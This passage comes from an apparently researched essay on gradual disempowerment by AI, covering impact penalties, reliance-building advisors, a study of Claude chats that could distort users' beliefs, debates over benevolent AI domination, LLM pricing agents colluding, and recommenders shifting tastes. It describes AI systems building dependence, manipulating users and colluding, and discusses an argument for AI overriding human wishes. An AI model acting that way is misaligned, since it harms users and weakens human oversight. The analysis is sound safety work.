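Other experiments found no such effect. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) reports that five weeks of assigned social and emotional AI use did not measurably increase self-reported dependency. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) discusses a four-week trial in which the type of chatbot and conversation had no significant effect on users. Participants who used the chatbot more did worse, but they chose how much to use it, so heavier use may not have been the cause. None of these trials lasted longer than five weeks, and most concerned personal conversations rather than office work. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) adds that existing studies of repeated use look at whether people rely on AI appropriately, not whether they can still reason well without it.

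Some evidence supports the assumption that reliance brings approval. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for instance by scripting a difficult personal message word for word. The most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 of 1.5 million conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more thumbs-up than average. But ratings were well below average where users had apparently acted on Claude's script or moral verdict, often with signs of regret, so the approval may not last once people see the results. The study did not follow users across conversations, so it can't show whether a person's approval rises as their reliance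 grows.

Oberman states several limits of the model. It covers one advisor and one person, so if the head had 20 advisors and capped each at 5%, together they could still direct everything she does. Advice affects the person only when she obeys it, which leaves out someone who reads a recommendation and forms a better plan of their own. The model also assumes that people's skills don't decline and that what they want doesn't change. An outside cap also depends on the people who enforce it, who may be relying on AI themselves.

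For requested delegation, the model's assumption that the most helpful answer builds no reliance, and that reliance never depends on the quality of the advice, matters more. The driver in Oberman's own example stopped checking because the directions were right. Suppose that each honest answer in the permit office converts 0.1% of the head's behaviour that doesn't yet follow the agent's advice. After 1,000 answers, the head would follow the agent 63% of the time, although the agent never tried to build reliance. Short sessions wouldn't prevent this, because they work by removing the agent's motive to build reliance, and this agent had none.

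### Keeping a longer account

The most direct repair is to keep a running total. If the city lets the agent take over at most 30% of the task types, counted from its arrival, the agent has to stop after 12 handovers. Armstrong and Levinstein already had something like this in mind when they penalized an AI's impact as a whole. Naiff and Goel describe a version that works step by step, in which the penalty at each step is

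γ · d(next state, its baseline) − d(current state, its baseline)

Summing these penalties with discounting cancels the intermediate terms. If the agent starts at the baseline, the total is γᵀ · d(final state, its baseline), where T is the number of steps, so forty small handovers incur exactly the same total penalty as one large one.

The cancellation makes the penalty depend only on the final state, but a permit office has no final month. Discounting also shrinks the final deviation. At γ = 0.95 it counts for only 13% of its size after 40 months, so the designer would have to discount very little. An agent could also hold all the work for years, return it just before the last assessment and incur no penalty. The caseworkers would get their files back without the skill to handle them, and the penalty would include that loss only if d measured fallback capacity.

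A running total with a fixed limit avoids the last-minute return, but it admits tasks in order of arrival, regardless of their benefit. The first 12 task types might save only a few minutes each, and the agent would then have to refuse a thirteenth that would halve the waiting time. In the simulated worlds introduced by *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), training with an impact penalty almost always made agents worse at their tasks, and no single penalty strength was clearly best. Lindner and colleagues add that a penalty on all impact also discourages good side effects that nobody thought to ask for. The city would have to keep the running total itself, because a total kept inside the agent would restart from zero when the head buys the next version.

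Another repair is to lengthen the inaction rollouts, so that the agent sees the slow effects of a handover before it accepts. Turner and colleagues compared the two simulated futures at one fixed time, which misses any later effects. Krakovna and colleagues compared them at every later step, with weights that shrink by a factor of γ at each step. At γ = 0.95 per month, everything beyond five years gets about 5% of the total weight, and at γ = 0.99 it gets about 55%.

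Forecasts that reach so far ahead have to be very accurate. Krakovna and colleagues could use a perfect model of their gridworlds, but no city has a perfect model of itself. An inequality in Oberman's supplement implies that if a forecast misplaces 5% of the probability at every step, its estimate of total value can be wrong by half the possible range at γ = 0.9 and by the whole range at γ = 0.95. These are worst cases, and a real forecast may do much better, but the assurance weakens as the horizon lengthens. Naiff and Goel point out that even lifting a finger may change the weather and, in time, which people are born, so a penalty should count only effects that somebody could have predicted. An office's gradual loss of competence may be predictable in general but not for a particular handover.

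Lengthening the agent's horizon conflicts with Oberman's result. A longer horizon makes slow losses visible to the agent, but it also makes cultivation worthwhile if the agent's reward includes approval. A designer could use two discount factors, a low one for approval and a high one for the penalty.

A fixed historical baseline needs no forecast. The city records how the office worked in the month the agent arrived and compares every later month with that record. A 5% limit on the total would stop the agent in month 3, when the third handover would bring the total to 7.5%. But like any starting-state baseline, this one counts changes against the agent even if it didn't cause them, and after a decade the city would still be judging the agent against a way of working that nobody wants to return to.

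The city could instead leave the baseline in place until the council votes to move it. If the council reviewed the office every four years and allowed 25% of the task types to change between reviews, a complete handover would take more than 12 years and need three public votes. Councillors could still approve each 25% change because it seemed modest, so they would need to see the total change since the agent arrived as well as the change since their previous vote.

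## Which losses of influence count as harm

From a running total, the council can see how much of the permit office's work has moved to the agent, but not whether anyone is worse off. Early impact measures were meant to avoid that question by penalizing change itself, regardless of what people value.

### The appeal of a value-free measure

Human values are hard to write down, and a designer who succeeded could put them directly into the agent's reward and would have little need for a penalty. A penalty that didn't depend on those values could also protect people when the reward was wrong. *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* quotes Alex Turner, lead author on the AUP papers, who hoped for a safeguard that would stop a powerful agent with a flawed objective from ruining things "without assuming anything about the objective". The post's author is quite sceptical that impact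 measures can do this.

On the podcast AXRP in 2021, host Daniel Filan asked Victoria Krakovna, who led the work on relative reachability, about someone who alters the climate so that a hurricane hits an important city. He asked how this differs from a side effect that hardly anyone minds, except that people care more about the hurricane. Krakovna replied that an impact measure probably can't be both value-agnostic and useful, a point she credited to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah.

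On his blog, TurnTrout, Turner keeps part of the original aim by separating impact that depends on one agent's values from "objective" impact, which matters to agents in general. When someone gets a promotion, whether the new position matters to her depends on her values, but the extra money is useful for many purposes.

Objective impact would cover some of what happens in the permit office, because authority over building permits serves many purposes. But if one caseworker had been approving her friends' extensions and delaying everyone else's, her loss of authority would be as large by this measure as an honest colleague's. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) similarly distinguishes a cruel dictator who loses control of a society from a public that loses democratic control. Distinguishing such cases requires a view about who ought to have the power.

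### Helping people and replacing them

Augmentation means AI helps a person do more or better work, while displacement means AI does the work in the person's place. Both change who does what, so counting tasks doesn't distinguish them.

Suppose the permit office has 100 building plans to check, and each check takes ten steps. In one arrangement, the agent does eight steps on every plan, and a caseworker weighs the result and decides. In another, the agent does all ten steps on 80 plans, and caseworkers do the other 20. The agent does 800 of the 1,000 steps either way, but people decide 100 cases in the first arrangement and only 20 in the second. Counting decisions instead of steps would show this difference, but it would fail to detect a loss of influence if caseworkers began to approve whatever the agent recommended, because they would still formally decide all 100 cases.

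The same difficulty arises with three cases in which a helper does nearly all the work:

| Case | Share of the work the helper does | Could the person do it alone? | Could the person refuse the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shopkeeper adds up her accounts with a calculator | 95% | Yes, slowly | Yes |
| A patient follows the advice of a trusted doctor | 95% | No | Yes |
| An office follows its software's advice on permits | 95% | No | No |

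The three cases are identical by task share. A test of whether the person could do the work alone would group the patient with the office, although few people think that patients lose anything important by not diagnosing themselves. The patient can decline the treatment or see another doctor, but the officials can't refuse the software's advice, because the law requires written reasons for overruling it and nobody in the office knows enough to write them.

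Whether people can refuse something is a matter of fact that a designer could measure, but the designer would also need to know which refusals matter. People can't refuse countless things that don't trouble them, such as the way their bank's computers round fractions of a cent. Residents who want only a quick permit may not mind that the office can't say no, while residents who expect officials to answer for what gets built will mind a great deal.

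### What any measure has to settle

One choice is whose influence to count. The head of the permit office, her caseworkers, the applicants and the neighbours of approved projects all have a stake. A handover that gives applicants more control may leave the neighbours with nobody to complain to.

The designer also has to choose which matters count when measuring influence. Losing the ability to word a refusal letter is trivial compared with losing the ability to decide whether a factory may stand beside a school, yet each might be one of the 40 task types. The designer also needs a baseline to compare the present with. One candidate is the office as it was when the agent arrived, but if that office had treated poorer applicants badly, returning to it would be an odd goal.

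The hardest question may be whether influence that someone exercises through a faithful AI counts as their own. If the agent carries out the head's policy more exactly than her staff did, she has gained influence over the city's buildings. If she also couldn't carry out any policy without the agent, she has become more dependent. Heitzig and Potham's measure emphasizes her gain in influence, while Oberman's emphasizes her dependence.

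Goal-agnostic measures still require such choices. They cover many possible goals instead of favouring one, but even a designer who draws goals at random has to choose the set to draw from. Suppose the set contains goals about getting fast, correct permits and goals about contesting a decision. The handover raises people's chance of achieving each permit goal from 60% to 90%, and lowers their chance of achieving each goal about contesting a decision from 90% to 30%.

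| Goals in the set | Expected number achieved before | Expected number achieved after |
|---|---|---|
| 8 about permits, 2 about contesting decisions | 6.6 | 7.8 |
| 5 about permits, 5 about contesting decisions | 7.5 | 6.0 |

The handover increases people's power with the first set of goals and reduces it with the second, though the office is the same. It counts as a gain whenever more than two-thirds of the goals are about permits. A designer could accidentally change the result, for instance by building the set from the office's database, which may have dozens of fields for an application's progress and one for appeals.

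How much weight to give inequality is also a value judgement, as it was in Heitzig and Potham's aggregate. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues offer a version of their considerate agent that considers the expected reward of the worst-off person instead of the sum over everyone. They take this from the maximin rule associated with the philosopher John Rawls, which judges a society by its worst-off member. Suppose a handover raises the expected reward of 1,000 applicants from 4 to 6 each and lowers that of 20 caseworkers from 5 to 2 each. The sum rises from 4,100 to 6,040, so an agent that considers the sum would accept. The worst-off person's expected reward falls from 4 to 2, so an agent that considers the worst-off would have a reason to decline.

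### Judging influence by a person's own values

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues explicitly define disempowerment partly in terms of a person's values. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are inauthentic to their values, or their actions are misaligned with those values. They define values as lasting principles that guide someone across many situations, rather than passing preferences.

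Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland, which would distort her beliefs. It might pressure her into ranking the economy above the forest when she doesn't see it that way. Or she might understand the facts and care about the forest but, short of time, let the assistant write a public comment that misstates her position.

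Under this definition, relying on a calculator is not disempowering. Sharma and colleagues say that someone who loses the ability to navigate by the stars but gains satellite navigation is no less empowered, because the lost skill wasn't needed to see the world accurately or act on one's values. A doctor creates what they call disempowerment potential, because she controls a patient's access to drugs and much of what he knows about his own health. Whether he is actually disempowered depends on whether she does what he considers to be in his interest.

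The office that can't refuse the software's advice is a harder case. Because the definition concerns what happens to people rather than what they can do, the officials aren't situationally disempowered if the advice happens to match their values, even though they could do nothing if it stopped matching. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe could occur with or without much situational disempowerment.

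The 1.5 million conversations the researchers searched were consumer chats with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from none to severe. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. Because researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what a person values, the main ratings measure the potential for distortion. The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had happened, such as a user regretting sending a message that Claude had drafted.

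| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | 0.01% to 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.018% |

The rates are low, but at 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000. The rates also vary by subject. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. The last column probably understates the true rates, because people who regret taking advice may not come back to tell the chatbot.

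The study probably misses much of the delegation that office workers request. Its rating scheme gives technical and low-stakes help the lowest score for distorting actions, and its first filter discards much of that help. A caseworker who asks Claude to compare a building plan with a zoning map would probably not appear in the results, however many times she asked. The method also treats each conversation separately, so it can't detect a gradual loss. Sharma and colleagues do suggest how their findings might connect to gradual disempowerment. Before AI agents compete with people directly, teams of people and AI assistants may outcompete people working alone. If the people in those teams have stopped acting on their own values, important work could drift away from human values while people still appear to be doing it.

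### What approval can prove

Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average ratings to potentially distorting conversations, even when the users had apparently adopted a false belief. Only users who had acted on Claude's scripts or moral verdicts, and who often regretted doing so, gave lower ratings.

That pattern helps show when to trust approval. Someone who regrets a message has seen what it did, but someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy against her doesn't know that anything went wrong, so her approval is part of the harm. In the permit office, nobody will notice that the office can no longer refuse until somebody tries to. The head's satisfaction and the applicants' thanks are good evidence that waits are shorter, but very weak evidence that the office can still refuse.

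The ratings are weak evidence in some respects. Users choose whether to leave one, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less distorting answer. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that people may have a robust desire to defer.

The researchers separately tested a preference model, which developers train to predict the answers people prefer and then use to train assistants. They had it choose the best of up to 32 answers by Claude to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Its choices were about as likely to be disempowering as an answer picked at random. Training with this preference model therefore wouldn't strongly encourage disempowering answers, as raw user ratings might, but it wouldn't remove them either.

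Longer experience with AI doesn't settle the question. For the Google-funded study *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Most felt that AI had made them more capable. One business owner had asked a chatbot for an investor presentation. After repeated assurances that it was nearly finished, the chatbot failed to deliver it ten hours before the meeting. She kept using the chatbot because she felt it had helped her far more in the rest of her life, including in leaving a religious cult.

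The same people rarely felt that AI gave them more power over institutions or the labour market, and one felt powerless about its effect on society. Beacock and colleagues caution that some of the personal gains may be illusory or may leave people less able later. The main participants all used AI daily, so they did not include anyone who had tried it and given it up.

Ignoring approval would also be a mistake. An agent that overrode the head's wishes because it had its own idea of her true interests would, however kindly, be replacing her value judgements with its own, which Sharma and colleagues warn against. A city could ask for approval later, once people have seen the results, and ask the neighbours and former caseworkers as well as the head. It could also run the office without the agent for a few weeks first, so that people can compare the two.

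### Whether a good handover is a loss at all

Even with perfect information about people's values, researchers could still disagree about whether handing decisions to an AI that serves those values well harms people. Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how AI could concentrate power, argues that it need not in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes. He objects that the argument for gradual disempowerment treats handing off decisions as bad in itself. He argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, that an aligned AI could be better on every count, and that refusing to hand over control to it could be a grave mistake.

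Davidson judges decisions by whether they are good for people, or are what people would have wanted. By that test, handing decisions to AI can increase someone's effective control, much as a good lawyer gives a client more control over a lawsuit than the client would have alone. He thinks people may reasonably come to see human decision-making as a risk to minimize, and compares it to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. In the permit office, refusing to hand decisions to AI would hurt people such as a family waiting months for a caseworker to approve a wheelchair ramp.

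The republican tradition in political philosophy, to which Oberman connects his measure of power, supports the opposite view. *Digital Domination* (2025) explains that republican philosophers think the common definition of freedom as the absence of interference, which Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, overlooks a kind of unfreedom they call domination. By Philip Pettit's definition, someone dominates another person to the extent that they have the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make, even if they never use that capacity.

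*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) argues that people would not be free under a superintelligent AI, even if it wished them well. It compares them to the subjects of a benevolent dictator and to pets with kind owners. Sparrow holds that people under another's power are free only if they can contest how it is used and ultimately remove whoever holds it. He grants that an AI might ask people what they want and then carry it out, as a civil service does for a legislature. But he objects that people couldn't stop a superintelligence that changed its mind, so they would still depend on its goodwill.

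The permit agent is very different from the machine Sparrow has in mind, which no human check could restrain. The idea of domination separates the three cases better than task shares did. A calculator has no will to impose. The doctor has power over her patient, but he can see someone else, and a medical board can revoke her licence. Bales gives a similar example of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, but doesn't disempower the players because the coach acts with their consent and for their benefit. The office can't refuse its software and has no such protection.

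It is less clear who dominates the office. The supplier does if it can change the software's advice whenever it likes. But when influence is lost gradually, it may pass to many systems and firms that no one directs. Pettit's definition of domination requires that people be subject to someone's will, so it does not fit that case well, even if the officials are just as helpless.

In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) replies that domination by the right kind of agent may not be so bad. If Sparrow were right, Luck argues, people should also hope that God doesn't exist, since a perfectly good God would have the same unchecked power. He then imagines a future humanity that grows decadent and fearful and decides to strike first at any alien civilisation that has or nearly has a superintelligent AI. An AI that could never act against human interests would let this happen. An AI able to do so would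 step in, and it seems the better one to have even though it dominates people. Luck concludes that people should want as much freedom as they can have while leaving room for justified interference, roughly as most parents do with their children.

Luck's example shows that freedom from domination isn't the only thing worth wanting. It helps less in deciding whether to accept a particular AI, because it stipulates that the AI interferes only when it is right to. God is good by definition in the conception Luck uses, whereas developers claim that their AI is good and other people have to check. Luck isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent.

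Part of the disagreement would remain even if nobody doubted the AI's goodness. Suppose that keeping the ability to take the work back reduces the agent's yearly benefit to the city by 2%, and that without this ability, an alignment failure would do harm equal to 40 years of that benefit. Someone who cares only about results should keep the ability if the chance of such a failure is above one in 2,000 a year, and give it up if the chance is lower. A republican would keep it even if the chance were zero, because republicans object to the officials' dependence itself. For an agent with any realistic chance of going wrong, though, both would often give the city the same advice.

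A good AI also can't fully replace people's own judgement. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) imagines people who become "happy slaves" to an AI that decides what they eat, whom they date and how they vote, and argues that citizens without autonomy can't vote freely. This is a problem for Davidson's test as well as Sparrow's. An AI can only do what people would have wanted if they still form wants that don't come from the AI.

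### The price of a value-laden measure

A designer who wants an impact penalty to distinguish help from harmful displacement needs some, though perhaps not all, of the knowledge of human values that impact measures were meant to make unnecessary. A city council could list a dozen decisions that people must remain able to contest, such as whether to demolish a home, without settling what makes a good city. Even a short list would leave disputes about whose influence counts and how to weigh one person's loss against another's gain. A council, unlike a designer, has procedures for settling such disputes.

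The list also goes out of date, and revising it is risky once people rely on the agent. If the agent asks residents what they value after they have spent ten years reading its explanations of planning policy, their answers may partly repeat what it told them. Losing influence could then lead people to value it less, so the penalty would shrink as the loss grew.

A value-free penalty also has the advantage of being independent of the reward. If the designer misunderstands what people want, the reward will be wrong, but the penalty will still restrain the agent. A value-laden penalty can repeat the designer's mistake. For example, a designer who thinks residents care only about fast permits will reward the agent for speed and leave the ability to contest a permit off the list of things to protect.

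## Pricing algorithms and recommender feeds as precedents

Many sellers use software to set prices, and social media companies use algorithms to choose which posts each person sees. Each system does a narrow job for whoever runs it, as the permit agent does for the head of the office. Researchers have studied what happens when many people use these systems, and their results provide a partial test of whether an impact penalty on each system would catch a change that builds up across all of them.

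### How separate algorithms keep prices high

A seller who charges too much usually loses customers to a cheaper rival. Sellers can avoid this by colluding, and antitrust law typically targets explicit agreements to do so. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether pricing algorithms could keep prices high without any agreement or communication.

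They simulated firms that set prices by Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each firm's algorithm keeps a table of estimates, in which Q(s, a) is the long-run profit it expects from charging price a when the firms' previous prices were s. After each period it revises the estimate for the price it has just charged:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (π + δ · max Q(s′, a′))

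Here π is the profit from that period and s′ is the latest set of prices. The maximum is over every price a′ the firm could charge next. The discount factor δ was 0.95, and α is the weight on new experience. The algorithm picks prices at random at first, then more and more often picks the price with the highest estimate.

In the basic version, two firms sell competing products that cost 1 per unit to make, and each chooses among 15 prices. Ordinary competition would lead both to charge about 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.9. Calvano and colleagues measured where profits settled between those two outcomes:

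profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The gain was between 70% and 90% across a wide range of settings for learning and experimentation. It was smaller with more firms, at 64% for three and 56% for four.

To find out why neither algorithm undercut the other, the researchers forced one to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price in the next period, and both then gradually returned to the old level, usually within five to seven periods. More than 95% of the time, the firm that cut its price first ended up worse off. Each algorithm had in effect learned that undercutting starts a price war, though nobody had programmed it to retaliate. Algorithms that couldn't remember past prices, and so couldn't retaliate, charged close to the competitive price.

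With middling settings, the algorithms took 850,000 periods on average to settle, which would be 97 years for a shop that changed its prices every hour. Their prices started rising much earlier, though.

### Petrol stations and language models

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studies a real market, German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The researchers didn't know which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in the signs of automated pricing at each station. Because stations that adopt such software may differ from those that don't, they used adoption by a brand's headquarters, which depends less on conditions at any one station.

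Adopting a pricing algorithm raised margins only at stations that had competitors. Assad and colleagues reported in a 2020 working paper that in markets with two stations, the average margin didn't change if one adopted but rose by 28% if both did. The margin is only the part of the price above the station's costs, so the price at the pump rose by a much smaller percentage.

Better demand prediction alone can't easily explain this pattern, because stations without competitors should have gained from it too. The evidence is indirect, however, and two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov, conclude only that the software may have softened competition.

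Language models can set prices without the long training that Q-learning needs. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave each of two simulated firms a pricing agent built on a language model and told the agents in everyday language to maximize long-term profit. The agents saw both firms' past prices and their own sales. The researchers didn't suggest colluding or avoiding price wars, and didn't tell the agents that the rival was also a computer. Prices and profits quickly rose above the competitive level. An August 2026 version of the paper reports the same result with GPT-5.2, a newer model.

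The wording of the instructions substantially affected prices. One version repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, while another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first brought profits close to those of a monopoly. The researchers also rewound some simulations and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so reasoning about price wars was at least part of the cause of the high prices.

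An owner could therefore get near-monopoly profits from an instruction that looks innocent. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found a similar result in a simulated market where firms choose how much of each product to sell. The agents divided the products among themselves.

### What one seller's penalty would register

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Station A installs pricing software in 2018 and station B does so in 2019, and their margins follow the German pattern. A penalty based on the average margin in this small market would depend on the baseline:

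| Baseline | A's deviation in 2018 | A's deviation in 2019 | B's deviation in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction since the start | 0% | 28% | 28% |
| Stepwise inaction | About 0% | About 0% | About 0% |

If the baseline is inaction since the start, A's deviation jumps in 2019 even though A has changed nothing, because the margin would now be lower without A's software. Both stations are penalized for the full increase, assuming that removing either program would bring the margin back down. A penalty on individual agents can therefore include an effect that neither agent has alone. It works better here than for the permit office's 40 suppliers, where removing any one agent would restore very little. With many sellers it might fail in the same way, because the others could keep prices high after one seller dropped its software.

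Using stepwise inaction as the baseline makes things worse, because doing nothing means leaving yesterday's price in place for a pricing agent. Once both stations charge a high price, keeping it there incurs no penalty but a large cut does, so the penalty would discourage the only move that could restore competition.

Even with the better baseline, the designer would need to know how much the software raises margins, and no station has that number. Assad and colleagues had to compare many local markets to find the 28% increase. The owner also bought the software to earn more, so a designer who exempts intended effects would exempt the higher margin, just as they would exempt the eggs broken to make an omelette.

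The designer could instead penalize the gap between the station's price and an estimate of the competitive price. This would target the harm directly, but the designer would have to estimate costs and demand, and decide in advance that drivers' savings matter more than the owner's profit. The penalty would no longer be a general penalty on impact.

### Rent software in court

Legal action against pricing software has mostly concerned sellers who share a program. The best-known case involves RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords daily. Prosecutors said the recommendations drew on confidential data from competing landlords. Common Dreams, a news site, cites a White House estimate that this kind of pricing cost US renters nearly $4 billion in 2023.

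A penalty could more easily cover the total effect of rent-setting software, because one company runs it for many landlords. But the designer would have to calculate the penalty for the whole system, since a penalty calculated for each building might register only a small rise in rent each year. Neither RealPage nor its customers had much reason to look at the total, since higher rents benefited both, and it was renters and governments that went to court.

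The US Department of Justice settled with RealPage in November 2025, and a federal judge has since approved the deal (Dixon, 2026). Fortune (2025) reported that the company would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing. The settlement restricts how RealPage can use landlords' sensitive data, and the department's filings distinguish between using such data to train a model and using it to recommend a particular rent (Department of Justice, 2025). RealPage must also remove or redesign features that limited price decreases or aligned prices between competitors, and accept a court-appointed monitor.

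State governments can continue their own case despite the Justice Department's deal with RealPage, as Perlman (2026) reports in *DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't End States' Antitrust Claims*. In the renters' separate case, a federal court approved a settlement of nearly $360 million, according to Strupp (2026) in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*.

Courts disagree about how much sellers must share before using the same software can count as collusion. In July 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived a case against Atlantic City casino hotels. *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Arnold & Porter, calls this the first federal appeals decision to let a claim of algorithmic price-fixing survive a motion to dismiss. Less than a year earlier, the Ninth Circuit had upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas hotels.

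Another law firm, Holland & Knight (2026), explains that the lower court in the Atlantic City case had found no allegation that the hotels pooled their data. But the appeals court read the complaint as alleging that the software processed each hotel's private data along with its competitors'. The ruling lets the case proceed but doesn't decide whether the hotels colluded.

New York's broader rule barred landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function". A federal judge blocked the state from enforcing it on 29 September 2026, partly because the rule covered software that uses only public data. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test* (2026) explains that the judge treated the recommendations as commercial speech, which the US Constitution protects, and called the decision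 a "close call".

The decision is preliminary. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York’s Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026), New York has asked the judge to reconsider, and a separate ban on helping landlords agree not to compete remains in force. New Jersey's law on rent software takes effect in July 2027.

These cases don't cover the most worrying behavior in the simulations. The algorithms that Calvano and colleagues simulated share no supplier or private data, and they reach high prices by tracking their rivals' prices. A landlord's own language model could do the same with public listings. Prosecutors would then have trouble finding an agreement, and the judge blocked the part of New York's law that covers software using public data.

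### Switching a feed's algorithm on and off

Recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what appears in a social media feed, could change political attitudes as well as what people read, but the evidence is mixed. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. These users engaged less with the platforms and saw different political content, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or polarization.

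A newer experiment suggests one reason why. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited active US users of X in the summer of 2023. At the start, about 76% were using the algorithmic feed, which is the default, and the rest were using the chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

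This table gives the effect of switching feeds, compared with similar users who stayed on the feed they already had:

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 points | −1.6 points |
| Gives priority to issues important to Republicans | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points |
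| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant at the 5% level, and none of the effects of switching it off were. An index combining the questions about policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction when people switched the algorithm on. That is a small change for one person, but it could matter if it happened to millions of voters.

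Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people followed. The algorithm promoted conservative content and led users to follow conservative political activists. Users kept following these accounts after the algorithm was turned off, so it still had some influence on their feeds.

The two halves of the experiment resemble two baselines for an impact penalty. Switching the algorithm off for an existing user is like stepwise inaction, because the algorithm may already have changed that user before the comparison begins. Switching it on for someone who has been using the chronological feed is closer to inaction since the start. A company that only tested switching the algorithm off could conclude that it had no political effect, even if it had changed people when they first used it.

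That interpretation isn't certain, because the researchers randomized which feed people used during the study but not which feed they had chosen beforehand. The 24% who had chosen a chronological feed may have been easier to influence. Neither switch had a significant effect on which party people supported or how hostile they felt towards the other side. The University of St.Gallen suggests that opinions on current issues change faster than political identities, which may take more than a few weeks to change.

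Changing the feed more directly can affect partisan hostility. Gauthier and colleagues cite an independent experiment that used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in people's X feeds. This changed how users felt about the other party. The experiment shows that the order of posts can matter, but it doesn't show how X's own ranking affects users.

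### Penalizing changes in what users want

A recommender that maximizes long-term engagement has an incentive to change users' tastes if some tastes are easier to satisfy. This would not show up as a problem in a standard measure of engagement, because the user keeps clicking. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), applies an impact penalty to this problem.

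In the paper's model, a user's tastes u and a post x are both lists of numbers, and the value of the post to the user is their product, u · x. The penalty compares how much users value the posts they choose with how much they would have valued the same posts under "safe" tastes:

D = Σ E[u · x − u_safe · x]

D is a sum over time. Suppose tastes and posts are directions on a circle, and a post's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the post and the user's tastes. A user's tastes start at 130°, and the recommender shows posts at 270° until the user's tastes point there too. Each later post there is worth 1 to the user, but would have been worth cos 140°, or −0.77, with the original tastes, so it adds 1.77 to D.

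Carroll and colleagues use two versions of safe tastes. The first is the tastes the user started with, which is a starting-state baseline. The second is the tastes the user would have developed with a recommender that shows random posts, a rough stand-in for having no recommender. They accept that neither is ideal. For example, penalizing every departure from the starting tastes could produce a system that tries to stop people from ever changing their minds.

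They tested the penalty on simulated users, because nobody can observe real users' tastes directly. A short-sighted recommender maximized immediate engagement, while the others planned for the long term:

| Recommender | Value by current tastes | Value by starting tastes | Value by tastes after random posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
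| Long-term, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender got the most engagement by moving users towards tastes that made them more predictable. The penalty led it to choose posts that also suited the tastes users started with, and engagement fell by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this as a slight drop, but a company that sells advertising would notice it.

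Those results assume that the designer knows exactly how users' tastes change. In practice, the designer would have to learn this from past clicks, so the researchers also trained a model on simulated histories. The model's estimates made the unpenalized recommender, the worst one, look much less harmful than it was. Its estimated score was 1.28 by users' starting tastes, when the true score was −0.08, and 2.05 by their tastes after random posts, when the true score was −1.09. The penalized recommender still had a higher estimated score, and training against the learned model reduced the shifts almost as well as training with exact knowledge.

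The method also needs a model of how users choose among the posts they see, though its estimates stayed reasonably accurate when that model was somewhat wrong. But the researchers designed the simulation so that the recommender had an incentive to manipulate users, and they don't claim that every real platform has this incentive.

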